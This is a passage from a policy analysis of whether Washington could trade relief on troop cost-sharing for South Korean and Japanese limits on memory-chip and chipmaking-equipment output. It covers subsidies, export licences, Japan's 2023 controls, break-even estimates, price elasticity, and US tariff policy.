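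In December 2024 the Commerce Department awarded Samsung up to $4.745 billion towards a planned $37 billion investment in Texas. It had proposed $6.4 billion that April, before Samsung scaled back its plans. SK hynix was to receive up to $458 million towards a $3.87 billion plant in Indiana. Each award covered about an eighth of the investment, and Washington would pay it in stages as construction progressed. The Trump administration has been willing to change such terms. In August 2025 it converted Intel's subsidies into a stake of about 10 percent, and officials discussed seeking stakes in other recipients.

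Unlike troop-cost relief, a subsidy goes to the company that accepts the limit. Samsung's award was worth about four years of South Korea's current payments for US troops. But most of it was for building in Texas, and Samsung probably gave up little by accepting the ceiling in China, because US export controls already made expansion there difficult. The Indiana plant is meant to package HBM, so Washington was paying SK hynix to increase the supply of a component that a limit on AI chips would restrict.

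### Licences for the factories in China

In China, Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes flash memory in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. All three factories depend on American machines. When the United States restricted exports of such machines to China in October 2022, it exempted the two companies for one year. In 2023 it granted them validated end-user status, which let them import what they needed without applying for each shipment.

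On 29 August 2025, four days after Trump and Lee Jae-myung met in Washington, the Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw this status. At the end of the year, it replaced the status with annual licences that limit quantity. Nam (2026), in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, reports that the licences cover some equipment but none for expanding the factories or upgrading their technology.

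South Korea did not agree to this limit in exchange for anything. Washington could impose it because the companies need American machines, and it had used the same method before. Bown recounts that the first US restrictions on Huawei failed in 2019 because Huawei bought its chips from South Korea and Taiwan instead. Washington then threatened to cut those suppliers off from American equipment and software. Factories in South Korea use much of the same equipment, so a US government determined to limit HBM could threaten to withhold it instead of offering Seoul a concession, although American chip designers would also suffer if Korean production stopped.

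### A cleanroom in Dalian and a factory in New York

In 2026 SK hynix tried to trade American investment for permission to expand in China. Its US subsidiary Solidigm was considering a $45 billion flash memory complex in New York. SK hynix argued that higher output at Dalian would help pay for the complex, and applied to export more American equipment there. US officials held up the licences, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The delay was awkward because a US tax incentive for the project had a year-end deadline (Wang, 2026, *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*).

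The two sides disagreed about what counts as expansion. SK hynix wanted to put machines into an existing, empty cleanroom, which Washington saw as a possible increase in capacity. Under the CHIPS Act rules of September 2023, which count only new space, filling that room might not have been an expansion. A second Federal Register (2023) notice revised the definition that December. An agreement to limit HBM would have to settle such questions in advance, because a company can raise output by adding machines, improving its yield or converting lines that make other memory.

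On 4 December 2026 Reuters reported that Solidigm had given up its option on the New York site. Ma (2026) repeats the report in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and adds that the investment might eventually have reached $100 billion. Solidigm said it was still looking at sites around the world. Lee (2026) had cited the dispute two days earlier, in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, to argue that Washington's plans depend on Korean companies.

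US officials let go of an investment about 40 times what South Korea pays each year for US troops rather than relax a limit on memory production in China. This suggests that Washington values limits on chipmaking in China far more than extra troop money, although officials may instead have been slow or doubted that the factory would be built. The same administration wants more memory made in the United States and in friendly countries, so it would probably not place that value on a limit that applied to South Korea itself.

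ITIF, a Washington think tank, has proposed a bargain that suits these priorities better, which it calls "chips-for-trade". Its *South Korea Should Choose Friends Over Foes for Semiconductor Production* (2025) recommends that Seoul put its own restrictions on chip dealings with China and ask Washington for protection from broad tariffs. ITIF expects sales to allied countries to gradually replace those lost in China, so South Korea's total output would not need to fall.

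### Japan's equipment controls of 2023

The American restrictions of October 2022 could not work for long without Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make machines that China could have bought instead. An analysis carried by The Republic of Agora (2023) warned that if allies filled the gap, US companies would lose sales and China would lose very little. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan announced its rules on 31 March, and from 23 July its companies needed a licence to export 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment. Exports to 42 friendly countries and territories face a simpler procedure. Japan's trade minister said the rules were not aimed at any one country, but they mainly affect China.

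Tokyo announced no payment or concession in return. On 28 March, three days before it published the rules, Japan had signed an agreement with Washington on battery minerals, which helped electric cars containing Japanese materials qualify for American tax credits. Neither government described the agreement and the rules as an exchange. Japan received a clearer benefit in December 2024, when Washington extended its controls to equipment that foreign companies make with American technology and exempted Japan because it had comparable rules.

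Japan also had its own reasons to cooperate. Teece and Linden (2023) write that the government wanted to depend less on China for important materials and to keep chip technology from leaking abroad. It also feared that American subsidies would draw away Japanese suppliers of chipmaking materials. A government that wanted good relations with the US chip industry could see some benefit in joining the controls without being paid.

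The rules have stayed in force, but they did not reduce Japan's total sales of equipment. Chinese factories bought large numbers of older machines that the rules did not cover, and in early 2024 about half of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China. A limit on total output would have stopped those sales too. Tokyo's ready acceptance of the 2023 rules is therefore a poor guide to how it would respond to such a limit.

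### Why troop costs stayed out

None of these arrangements involved a concession on troop costs or a new security guarantee. The 1986 text contains nothing on either. In Washington, the departments responsible for the alliance argued for asking less of Japan on trade. Before Reagan met Japan's prime minister in January 1985, a Treasury official proposed demanding import targets. The idea had broad support until Secretary of State George Shultz and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger reminded Reagan of "our larger interests in Japan". Two years later the tariffs went ahead, and in a June 1987 statement Reagan still called Japan "a staunch friend and ally".

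Japan made concessions on chips and on troop costs at about the same time. It signed its first SMA in 1987, the year of the tariffs, and a broader one in 1991, the year of the second chip agreement. Its host-nation support rose by 62 percent between those two years. Tokyo had an opportunity then to offer restraint on chips in place of money for troops, but it seems not to have tried.

The recent cases are weaker evidence against such a trade. When Washington sought help with its chip controls in 2023, its SMA with Japan ran until March 2027 and its SMA with South Korea until the end of 2025. Neither ally was facing a new demand, so Washington had no relief to offer. Now that Japan's agreement is about to expire and Tokyo faces a demand for 3 trillion yen, Washington could offer it relief in exchange for chip limits.

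## What relief is worth against what a chip limit costs

If South Korea paid the $10 billion a year that Trump has named, its bill for US troops would rise by about $8.9 billion. Samsung's chip division and SK hynix together made that much operating profit in less than six days in the third quarter of 2026. Unless limiting output raised memory prices, relief from even that demand would compensate South Korea for a cut in chip output of at most about 1.6 percent. Japan's chip equipment industry is much smaller and less profitable, so relief from Washington's current demand on Tokyo could cover a cut of roughly 6 to 23 percent in equipment sales.

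These are upper bounds, because they assume that each ally would otherwise have paid everything Washington asked for.

### Valuing relief

Relief is worth the increase demanded multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, and earlier disputes suggest that chance is low. South Korea's first increase in 2021 was about 3 percent of what Trump had demanded, and Japan's was about 1.4 percent. These shares can be used as probabilities because paying 3 percent of a demand for certain has the same expected cost as a 3 percent chance of paying all of it.

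The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- the ally cares only about the expected cost, and would pay nothing extra for certainty or for a promise on troop numbers;
- all the extra money would have gone abroad;
- Washington keeps its promise and does not ask for the same sum under another name;
- the limit and the relief last equally long, so that one year of each can be compared.

The first makes relief look less valuable than it may be, and the next two make it look more valuable.

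Seoul pays about $1.1 billion a year in host-nation cost-sharing. A demand for $5 billion would be an increase of $3.9 billion, and relief from it is worth between $0.12 billion and $3.9 billion a year. For a demand of $10 billion, the range is $0.27 billion to $8.9 billion. The true value is probably closer to the low end, since Seoul's current agreement protects it until the end of 2030.

Washington wants Tokyo to pay 389 billion yen a year more than the present average, or $2.4 billion at 160 yen to the dollar. If Washington got 1.4 percent of the increase it wants, as it did last time, Tokyo would pay only 5 billion yen more, or $34 million. That estimate is too low for 2026, because Tokyo is already considering an increase of 89 billion yen. An American offer to freeze the payment would therefore save Tokyo at least that much, about $560 million a year. Japan as a whole would gain less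 than its government saved, because some of the money would have been spent on protecting bases in Japan.

### What South Korea's chipmakers earn

South Korea exported $62.98 billion of chips in November 2026, up 265 percent from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Chips made up 51.8 percent of the country's exports that month, Park Ji-eun (2026) reports in *South Korea's November Exports Hit a Record $121.6 Billion*.

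Samsung's chip division earned 106.5 trillion won in operating profit on sales of 147.1 trillion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). SK hynix earned 83.3 trillion won on sales of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80 percent (Nam 2026, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*). Their combined operating profit was 189.8 trillion won, about $143 billion at the late-October rate of roughly 1,330 won to the dollar.

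At that pace they would make about $571 billion a year in profit on sales of $757 billion. South Korea's 2026 payment for US troops equals about 18 hours of that profit.

The two companies earned much less a year earlier. Samsung's operating profit rose by 783 percent over the year and SK hynix's by 632 percent, which implies that they made about 23.5 trillion won combined in the same quarter of 2025, including profit from Samsung's other businesses. The cost of a chip limit therefore depends heavily on when the governments agree to it.

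### What Japan's equipment makers sell

The Semiconductor Equipment Association of Japan (SEAJ) expects the country's manufacturers to sell 6.55 trillion yen of chipmaking equipment in the fiscal year to March 2027. Eastmoney's *SEAJ Sharply Raises Its Forecast for Japanese Chip Equipment Sales* (2026) reports that this would be 26 percent more than the year before and a record for the third year in a row. The forecast equals about $41 billion, an amount South Korea's chip exporters earned in less than three weeks of November.

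The July forecast may already be too low. SEAJ's three-month average of monthly sales was up 26.9 percent on the year in June (SEAJ 2026, *Japanese Semiconductor Equipment Industry Posts June 2026 Billings of ¥513,610 million*), and its September figure was up 48.2 percent (Eastmoney 2026, *Japan's September Chip Equipment Orders Rise 48.2 Percent*). Exports have accelerated too, with a broader category of chips, components and chip equipment up 49.7 percent in October (CEO Magazyn Polska 2026, *Japan Sets an Export Record*).

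Equipment makers have lower profit margins than memory makers. Kokusai Electric, which makes machines that deposit thin films on wafers, earned an adjusted operating profit of 22.5 billion yen on sales of 88.6 billion in the quarter to September, a margin of 25 percent, according to EconoTimes' *KOKUSAI ELECTRIC Revenue Rises 35.5% on Chip Equipment Sales* (2026). If the whole industry had the same margin, it would earn about 1.66 trillion yen ($10 billion) a year. Other companies may well have higher margins, in which case relief could cover only a smaller cut.

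### How large a cut the relief would cover

If prices do not change, a country loses at least the profit on the output it cuts. It loses only this profit if the workers and suppliers find other work at once and the company avoids all its other production costs. If none of this happens, the country loses all the revenue from that output, which is the most it can lose. Dividing the relief by annual profit in the first case, and by annual sales in the second, gives the largest share of output the country could cut with the relief still covering its loss.

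| Relief | Value per year | Cut repaid, counting lost profit | Cut repaid, counting all lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul, $10 billion demand, low estimate | $0.27bn | 0.05% | 0.04% |
| Seoul, $5 billion demand, in full | $3.9bn | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Seoul, $10 billion demand, in full | $8.9bn | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Tokyo, low estimate | $0.03bn | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Tokyo, the increase it is considering | $0.56bn | 5.4% | 1.4% |
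| Tokyo, in full | $2.4bn | 23% | 5.9% |

South Korea's two columns are close together because profit makes up three-quarters of its chipmakers' sales. Much of the uncertainty about Japan comes from the profit margin and from how quickly equipment workers could find other jobs. The Japanese figures also leave out wafers and chemicals, so if Tokyo had to limit those too, the same relief would have to cover a larger industry.

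A 1.6 percent cut would do very little to slow AI. At their current growth rate, sales of AI computing power would make up the loss in about six days.

The result for South Korea is much more favourable at the profits of late 2025, when full relief from a $10 billion demand would have covered a cut of about 13 percent. In a slump, with prices low and factories partly idle, a ceiling might cost almost nothing when the governments signed it and bind only later, as demand recovered. Seoul may have to wait a long time for a slump, because SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030. Its executives have an incentive to tell investors this, but the company has backed the forecast with large expansion plans.

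### A ceiling on HBM alone

Washington would need to limit only HBM, but the record profits also come from ordinary server memory and storage drives. Full relief from the $10 billion demand would cover the profit lost from an HBM cut of about 8 percent if HBM earned a fifth of the two companies' profit, or about 3 percent if it earned half.

A ceiling on HBM would also cost the companies less than their lost HBM profit, since they could switch some production lines to other memory. Park Ji-eun explains that their shift towards HBM has restricted the supply of ordinary DRAM. The contract price of a standard 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $45 in July to $51 in November. If a production line switched from HBM to ordinary DRAM kept 90 percent of its profit, the limit would cost a tenth as much, and full relief could pay for a cut of nearly 80 percent in HBM instead of 8 percent.

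That is the best case for an exchange. In practice, the extra DRAM would lower DRAM prices, and equipment used only for stacking HBM would stand idle. But an HBM ceiling that lets companies use their factories for other products is a better subject for a bargain than a ceiling on all memory, and it would limit AI chips more directly.

Buyers could soften the limit's effect, though. In *Demand Is Twice Supply*, Dong (2026) describes SK hynix's response to press reports that a large customer, said to be Nvidia, was replacing 12-layer HBM stacks with eight-layer ones. The company explained that customers wanted to build more AI processors from a limited supply of memory. The same number of layers makes 50% more stacks when each has eight layers instead of 12. A ceiling on total HBM capacity would therefore reduce the number of AI chips by a smaller percentage than it reduced memory, though each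 chip would have less memory.

### When lower output brings in more money

The break-even figures assume that prices stay the same, but a shortage usually raises them. The change in revenue depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*. If *e* is 0.5, a 1 percent price rise reduces the quantity buyers purchase by about 0.5 percent.

If demand has constant elasticity *e*, the quantity sold, *q*, varies as the price to the power −*e*, so the price varies as *q* to the power −1/*e*. Revenue is price times quantity, so it varies as *q* to the power (1 − 1/*e*). If *e* is below 1, this exponent is negative and producers earn more by selling less.

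| Elasticity | Price after a 10% cut | Revenue | Revenue if fixed-price contracts cover half of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +23% | +11% | −1% |
| 1 | +11% | no change | −6% |
| 2 | +5% | −5% | −8% |

Contracts would limit SK hynix's gain from higher prices. Its long-term agreements with 14 large customers cover more than half of its production capacity for 2027 and 2028 and keep prices within agreed bands. For simplicity, the last column of the table assumes that contract prices are fixed and that the company delivers everything it has promised. The whole cut then falls on the other half of its output, and the higher price applies only to what remains of that half. At an elasticity of 0.5, this turns a gain of 11 percent into a loss of just under 1 percent. If the bands allowed some increase, the result would fall between the two. A limit that began after 2028, or that allowed the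 companies to renegotiate their contracts, would cost them less.

Profit can rise even when revenue falls, because making less costs less. At SK hynix's margin of 80 percent, each 1 percent of output costs about 0.2 percent of revenue to produce. If the company could avoid all of that cost, a small cut in output would raise its profit as long as *e* was below 1.25. If it could avoid none of that cost, *e* would have to be below 1.

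The calculation so far treats the Korean companies as the only suppliers, but higher prices would help competitors expand, as they helped Korean companies in the 1980s. If South Korea supplies a share *s* of the market and other producers expand output by *h* percent for every 1 percent rise in price, the elasticity of demand that South Korea faces is (*e* + (1 − *s*)*h*) / *s*.

With a market elasticity of demand of 0.5 and a South Korean market share of 70 percent, the effect of a 10 percent cut in output depends on how much rivals expand. If they cannot expand at all, the elasticity facing South Korea is 0.71, and the cut raises its revenue by 4 percent. If they expand output by 2 percent for each 1 percent rise in price, the elasticity is 1.57, and the cut lowers revenue by 4 percent. New factories take years to build, so South Korea's revenue would rise at first and fall later. Including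 Micron in the limit would postpone the loss, but would require Washington to restrain an American company.

### What the current market suggests

Buyers have accepted very large price increases. According to Park Ji-eun (2026), in *Samsung's Quarterly Operating Profit Passes 100 Trillion Won*, Samsung's memory revenue reached 140.7 trillion won in the third quarter, up 427 percent in a year. Its factories cannot have increased their output fivefold, so most of the rise must have come from prices. Data centre construction was also increasing how much memory buyers wanted at any given price, so this does not prove that demand is inelastic.

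SK hynix told analysts in October that customers wanted more than twice what it could supply, and that its DRAM and HBM capacity was "effectively sold out" through 2029, counting volumes still under negotiation. If buyers really want twice as much at today's price, the market would balance at four times that price if the elasticity of demand is 0.5, and at 1.4 times if it is 2. But in a shortage, buyers often ask for more than they need to get a larger share. SK hynix takes deposits to discourage this, but only from customers who sign long-term agreements.

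Other evidence suggests that demand would respond more. Nvidia's reported switch to smaller stacks economises on memory. Not every kind of memory is getting more expensive, since the contract price of a standard flash memory chip fell by 8 percent in November, from $30.60 to $28.20. Memory is also now too large a part of the bill for customers to ignore. World chip sales were $517.7 billion in the third quarter, according to the US industry association's figures in Eastmoney's *Global Semiconductor Sales Reach $517.7 Billion in the Third Quarter of 2026*. Sales by Samsung's chip division and SK hynix came to about 37 percent of that.

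If the large cloud companies set a budget for memory and buy whatever it allows, their demand has an elasticity of exactly 1, and a cut in output leaves revenue unchanged. SK hynix expects those companies to increase their capital spending by more than 60 percent in 2027, so the budgets are growing quickly. Most plausibly, short-run demand for memory as a whole has an elasticity below 1. Whether South Korea gained from a cut would then depend on contracts and competitors.

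If a limit raised the companies' profits, *C* would be negative, and South Korea would need no relief to accept it. At an elasticity of 0.5, with no fixed-price contracts, a 10 percent cut would make buyers pay about $84 billion more a year for less Korean memory. Washington would give up at most $8.9 billion in cost-sharing payments for a policy that cost American and other buyers more than nine times as much.

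The price effect is harder to judge for Japanese equipment. A memory maker with an 80 percent margin would pay much more for a machine it needed, but some customers have alternatives. Japan's five largest equipment makers sold 1.47 trillion yen of machines in China in the year to March 2026, down at least a tenth. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, cites a Nikkei Asia report that attributes the fall to Beijing's support for domestic suppliers. Japan would therefore lose more from limiting machines that Chinese or American companies also make than from limiting those with few substitutes.

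### Slower growth instead of a cut

Governments could agree to hold chip output at its present level instead of cutting it. Companies would not have to close production lines or dismiss workers, but the cost would be the sales they would otherwise have added.

SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by around 25 percent in 2027. If Korean memory output would otherwise grow steadily at that rate, a freeze would leave it 20 percent below its expected level after one year. At current prices and margins, the companies would forgo about $69 billion of profit in the first year and, if the growth would otherwise have continued, about $229 billion in the second. They would save their planned spending on expansion, but even half of the first year's loss would be nearly four times the largest possible relief.

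Relief worth $8.9 billion would cover a much looser limit, one that let output grow by about 22 percent in the first year instead of 25. It would not cover a second year at the slower rate, because output would already be below the expected level when that year began.

A freeze would first eliminate jobs in construction and equipment. According to *SK hynix Reports Net Profit of 173.68 Trillion Won for the First Three Quarters* (Yang Liang, 2026), SK hynix plans to bring its M15X factory up to full capacity by the end of 2026, open the first plant at a new site in Yongin, and raise its investment substantially in 2027. A freeze would leave much of that new capacity without a purpose. It would be cheaper for governments to agree on a limit before a company built a factory than after.

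Part of the cost would fall on Japan. TechNews' *Japanese Chip Equipment Sales Set to Pass 6 Trillion Yen for the First Time* (2026) attributes SEAJ's higher forecast to investment in advanced logic for AI servers and in DRAM, mainly for HBM. If, for example, a chipmaker replaces a tenth of its machines each year and buys another tenth to expand, freezing its output would end the second set of purchases and halve its suppliers' sales to it. A freeze that Seoul accepted in return for relief could therefore cut Japanese equipment sales deeply without Tokyo agreeing to it or receiving anything in return.

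Conversely, if Japan limited exports of machines that South Korean factories could not get elsewhere, Samsung and SK hynix would expand more slowly. Washington could buy that limit from Tokyo for a few billion dollars at most, but companies in South Korea would bear much of the loss. Seoul would object and could offer the Japanese manufacturers higher prices or ask Washington for relief of its own.

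### Who gains and who pays

The treasury would receive all of the relief, but a limit would cost it only the lost tax revenue. It could therefore gain from a bargain that made the country poorer.

If Seoul collects a quarter of chip profits in corporate tax, roughly the top rate before investment credits, the two companies' chip profits would bring in about $143 billion a year. At the break-even cut of 1.6 percent, the treasury would gain $8.9 billion in relief and lose $2.2 billion in tax, while the companies would lose $6.7 billion after tax. If the government compensated them in full, it would have nothing left. If it paid them nothing, it could accept a cut of up to 6 percent before its own budget suffered, but shareholders would then lose about $27 billion a year. These figures leave out income tax on wages, which would lower the 6 percent limit somewhat.

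Japan's treasury has an even stronger incentive to accept. At a tax rate of 30 percent, 1.66 trillion yen of equipment profit yields about 500 billion yen in tax. If Tokyo expected to pay everything Washington wants for the troops, full relief would be worth more than the corporate tax lost from any cut below 78 percent. If it expected to pay only the 89 billion yen increase it is considering, the break-even cut would be 18 percent. The finance ministry and the equipment makers would judge such an offer very differently.

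Shareholders in South Korea's chipmakers have a lot to lose from a limit. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to them for 2026, equal to 66 years of the current payment for US troops. Samsung's cash dividend for the third quarter alone was 30 trillion won. On the day SK hynix published its results, its shares rose by almost 11 percent and South Korea's main stock index by more than 6 percent. A limit would also affect savers outside the industry. Many of the shareholders are foreign, though, which reduces the loss to South Korea. If foreigners owned half of each company, full relief from the $10 billion demand would cover a cut of 2.5 percent instead of 1.6 percent.

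A limit that raised memory prices would help Samsung's chip division but hurt its phone, television and appliance businesses, which buy memory. Those businesses lost 0.8 trillion won in the quarter in which the chip division made 106.5 trillion. Higher prices would also hurt other South Korean manufacturers that need chips.

A government that relied less on chips could absorb a limit more easily. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026) reports that the industry minister, Kim Jung-kwan, wants to develop other sources of growth. Exports other than chips grew by 35 percent in the year to November, but car exports fell by 3 percent. Seoul might use money saved on troops to help other industries grow, but even a saving of $8.9 billion a year is less than South Korea earned from chip exports in five days of November.

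## Arguments for and against the exchange

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to trade troop-cost relief for a limit on chip output, or to use chips as leverage in cost-sharing talks. Several published proposals contain part of the idea. MIRI's draft agreement mentions security among the benefits that might attract reluctant countries, but does not discuss troop costs. Under ITIF's "chips-for-trade" proposal, Seoul would restrict its dealings with China in return for protection from tariffs. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recommends "binding plurilateral sectoral trade agreements in strategic sectors", which could in principle include a production ceiling.

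Officials have come closer than researchers to linking chips with defence. In September 2026 a South Korean presidential official confirmed that chip investment was part of wider talks with Washington that also covered nuclear-powered submarines. The official said these issues were "sometimes affecting each other", according to The Next Web's *South Korea confirms chip investment talks with US as tariff threat grows*. The article infers that a concession on chips could be traded against a defence issue. But the concession Washington wanted was more chip factories in the United States, not limits on chip output.

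### Designing the offer

The exchange would be easiest to arrange with Japan, whose SMA expires on 31 March 2027. Tokyo is considering paying about 300 billion yen a year, and Washington wants about 600 billion. The new agreement could set a basic payment of 300 billion yen and an equal supplement (about $1.9 billion). Washington would waive the supplement in each year that Japan's equipment makers stayed within an agreed ceiling. This would be similar to how Reagan lifted his chip tariffs in stages in 1987. The agreement would also state the ceiling's value, whereas no value was stated for South Korea's naval mission in 2020.

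The ceiling would probably need a separate agreement. A Special Measures Agreement (SMA) makes exceptions to a rule about who pays for US forces, and a limit on chipmaking machines does not help maintain them. The two agreements could refer to each other and run for the same term. Since both governments want to settle the SMA by the end of December, they have no time to negotiate a ceiling as well. They could extend the current SMA by a year, as they did in 2021, and use the time to consult the companies and agree on what to count.

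This design is risky for Japan. Tokyo can now refuse to pay the 600 billion yen supplement. If it signed an agreement that made the supplement payable unless Washington certified compliance, it would owe the money whenever Washington withheld certification. Tokyo would therefore need a neutral body to judge whether its companies had kept to the ceiling.

The timing is much worse for South Korea. Its SMA runs until the end of 2030. By then, annual sales of AI computing power would be about 39 times their present level if they kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and 16 times if they only doubled each year. A limit that began with the next SMA would come too late to slow most of that growth. To start sooner, the two governments would have to amend an agreement that already protects Seoul, so Washington would have to offer more than a promise not to ask for money.

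The present US administration might be interested in a narrower bargain, in which Japan ends sales of chipmaking equipment to China in return for relief from US demands for higher host-nation payments. At a profit margin of 25 percent, Japan's five largest equipment makers earned about 370 billion yen on the machines they sold in China in the year to March 2026. If Washington dropped its whole demand, Japan would save up to 389 billion yen a year, slightly more than the profit it would lose. If Tokyo expected to settle halfway, at 450 billion yen, keeping the payment at its present 211 billion would save enough to cover about 65 percent of the lost profit.

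Washington already wants to restrict China's access to these machines, so it might well accept such terms. But Beijing could retaliate, and Chinese suppliers would permanently take some of the business. The bargain would also limit chipmaking only in China, since Japanese companies could sell many of the same machines to factories in South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, which make most of the parts for advanced AI chips.

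Some historical evidence supports linking trade with alliances. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), the political scientist Paul Poast studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945. Earlier research had mostly looked at signed alliances, so Poast also included negotiations that failed. He matched negotiations in which a government offered trade concessions with similar ones in which none did, and found that the offers substantially raised the chance of an agreement.

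Matching cannot fully rule out that governments offered trade mainly when they already expected to succeed. Poast's governments were also using trade to win a military alliance, whereas Washington would be using its claim to payments for its troops to win an economic sacrifice from South Korea and Japan, which have been its allies for over seventy years. His finding is better evidence that linkage can work at all than that it would work here.

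### Paying to end a threat

Washington would be offering to drop a demand that it created. If Japan gave up equipment sales to avoid a threefold increase in its troop payment, it would pay the same as before and have a smaller industry. Rewarding the demand would also encourage larger ones. Trump doubled his figure for South Korea to $10 billion. If Seoul thought both demands equally likely to succeed, this more than doubled the value of a promise to drop the demand, at no cost to Washington.

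Allies sometimes pay to end threats. South Korea pledged $350 billion in return for a lower tariff, even though most of its goods had entered the United States duty-free before 2025. But Washington could impose that tariff immediately, whereas it cannot collect a higher troop payment until the host country signs an agreement to pay it.

Washington could better answer the objection by reducing what its allies already pay. Taking over Japan's current SMA costs would save Japan 157.7 billion yen a year, enough to cover the lost profit from a cut of about 9.5 percent in equipment sales. Japan would gain the full amount because the United States would bring in dollars to pay Japanese workers. Taking over South Korea's whole payment would cover a cut of only about 0.2 percent in its chipmakers' output. Washington would also lose money it now receives, which makes the offer more credible but makes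 Washington less likely to offer it.

Cronin criticizes Washington's pressure on Seoul by drawing on Thomas Schelling, Alexander George and Robert Art, who taught that coercion succeeds when the demands are limited, the threats are proportionate and the other side can comply without humiliation. By that standard, demanding about nine times the present payment is a poor way to begin. A chip limit presented as a contribution to common security would be less humiliating than a larger bill. But limiting Korean chips would add to the damage Cronin fears to industrial cooperation between the United States and South Korea.

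The threat of withdrawal behind the demand may also be weak in Japan. Hirohito Ogi, a former defence ministry official, argues in the Institute of Geoeconomics' *Beyond a Zero-Sum Approach to U.S.-Japan Defense Burden Sharing* that Washington cannot plausibly threaten to leave while it wants to deter China. It needs bases to do so, and he thinks only Japan can provide them effectively. Any cuts are more likely to fall on the US Army, which has few troops in Japan but many in South Korea. If Ogi is right, Tokyo should concede little in return for a promise on troop numbers.

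Much of the Japanese public is less confident. CSIS's *Japan’s Response to Trump 2.0* (2025) cites an Asahi Shimbun poll in which 77 percent of respondents did not think the United States would defend Japan in a crisis. In a Yomiuri Shimbun poll in June 2025, only 22 percent trusted the United States greatly or somewhat, the lowest share since the poll began in 2000. These polls measure trust, not willingness to pay. People who doubt American protection may want to spend more to keep it or see no point in paying for it. Either way, they have reason to doubt an American promise to stop asking for money.

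Brian Blankenship's *The Burden-Sharing Dilemma* (2023) helps explain when US pressure on allies to contribute more works. Drawing on case studies of US alliances formed during the Cold War, he argues that Washington wants larger contributions but also wants to keep its influence over its allies. An ally that builds up its own forces depends less on the United States and can resist it more easily. He finds that Washington can reduce this problem by combining threats of abandonment with assurances of protection.

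The dilemma hardly applies to host-nation support, because paying for American troops does not make an ally more independent. Washington therefore loses no influence by asking for the money. Blankenship's work also suggests that relief from these payments is a weak offer on its own. If Washington added a commitment on troop numbers, the ally would gain reassurance as well as money, and might accept a somewhat tighter limit on chip output.

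### How long the relief would last

Relief written into a Special Measures Agreement (SMA) would last about five years at most, and West Germany's relief lasted only about eighteen months. A company deciding whether to build a factory has to plan much further ahead.

Japan's recent experience shows that American relief can arrive late. Washington agreed on 22 July 2025 to lower its tariff on Japanese cars, but Trump did not order the change until 4 September. CSIS reports an estimate that the delay cost Japanese carmakers $20 million a day, or about $880 million over 44 days. That is more than the increase in troop payments that Tokyo is now considering would cost over a year and a half. The later documents also let Washington raise tariffs if Japan declines to fund a chosen investment.

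Annual terms would limit the damage, because neither government would have to trust the other for more than a year at a time. Washington could waive each year's supplement in advance, and Japan could suspend the ceiling if the waiver did not arrive. Even a short limit could matter. If growth would otherwise have continued at its current rate, a three-year freeze would leave AI chip sales at about 6 percent of their expected level.

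But a limit that companies can reverse each year is more expensive than one they can plan for, because they would have to keep machines and trained staff ready in case it ended. If they postponed a new plant instead, they would save that money but need several years to recover the lost output. Annual terms would therefore suit a ceiling on how intensively existing factories run better than a ban on new ones.

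### Washington wants more chips, made in America

A harder problem for the exchange is that the US government is pressing its allies to expand chip production in the United States. A presidential proclamation of 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), found that imported chips threatened national security. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully manufactures only about 10 percent of those it needs.

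Trump used Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which covers imports that threaten national security, to put a 25 percent tariff on a narrow group of advanced computing chips. He exempted chips bound for US data centres, research, start-ups and several other uses. These data centres buy most AI chips, so the administration probably would not have exempted them if it wanted the chips to be scarcer.

The proclamation also raised the possibility of a second stage, with "significant" tariffs on a wider range of chips and on chipmaking equipment, and better terms for companies that invested in American production. In September the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that chip companies producing in the United States would pay no duty and that others should expect tariffs, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). In Asia News Network's *When the chips are down*, Troy Stangarone, an analyst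 at Carnegie Mellon University, had likewise said that the administration's aim with an earlier threat was to get more investment in US chip production.

Trump is still pressing companies to build in the United States. In early December, after attending a groundbreaking ceremony for the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in Arizona, he warned that those that did not could face tariffs of up to 300 percent, depending on the industry (Lee Min-hyung 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). An analysis cited by The Next Web found that Samsung and SK hynix would have to invest about six and a half times as much in the United States as they do now to match TSMC.

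Samsung and SK hynix would gain more from avoiding a US chip tariff than Seoul would from avoiding a larger payment for US troops. Washington's promise of equal treatment would not protect the two companies from a tariff that applied to everyone. Washington is now using the threat of a tariff to ask for more factories.

### The November findings on excess capacity

One American complaint resembles an argument for limiting output. On 25 November, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR 2026) found that 14 economies, including South Korea and Japan, were harming US commerce through "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing. It acted under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government retaliate against foreign trade practices it judges unreasonable.

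The finding on South Korea names semiconductors. Its objections are that two Korean companies hold more than 70 percent of the world DRAM market and 51 percent of sales of NAND, the flash memory used for storage, and that the government supports a planned group of chip factories in the south-west. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, said such plans were "increasing supply overseas without actually increasing consumption overseas", as Lee Gyu-lee (2026) reports in *Korea challenges US claims of state-led manufacturing overcapacity*.

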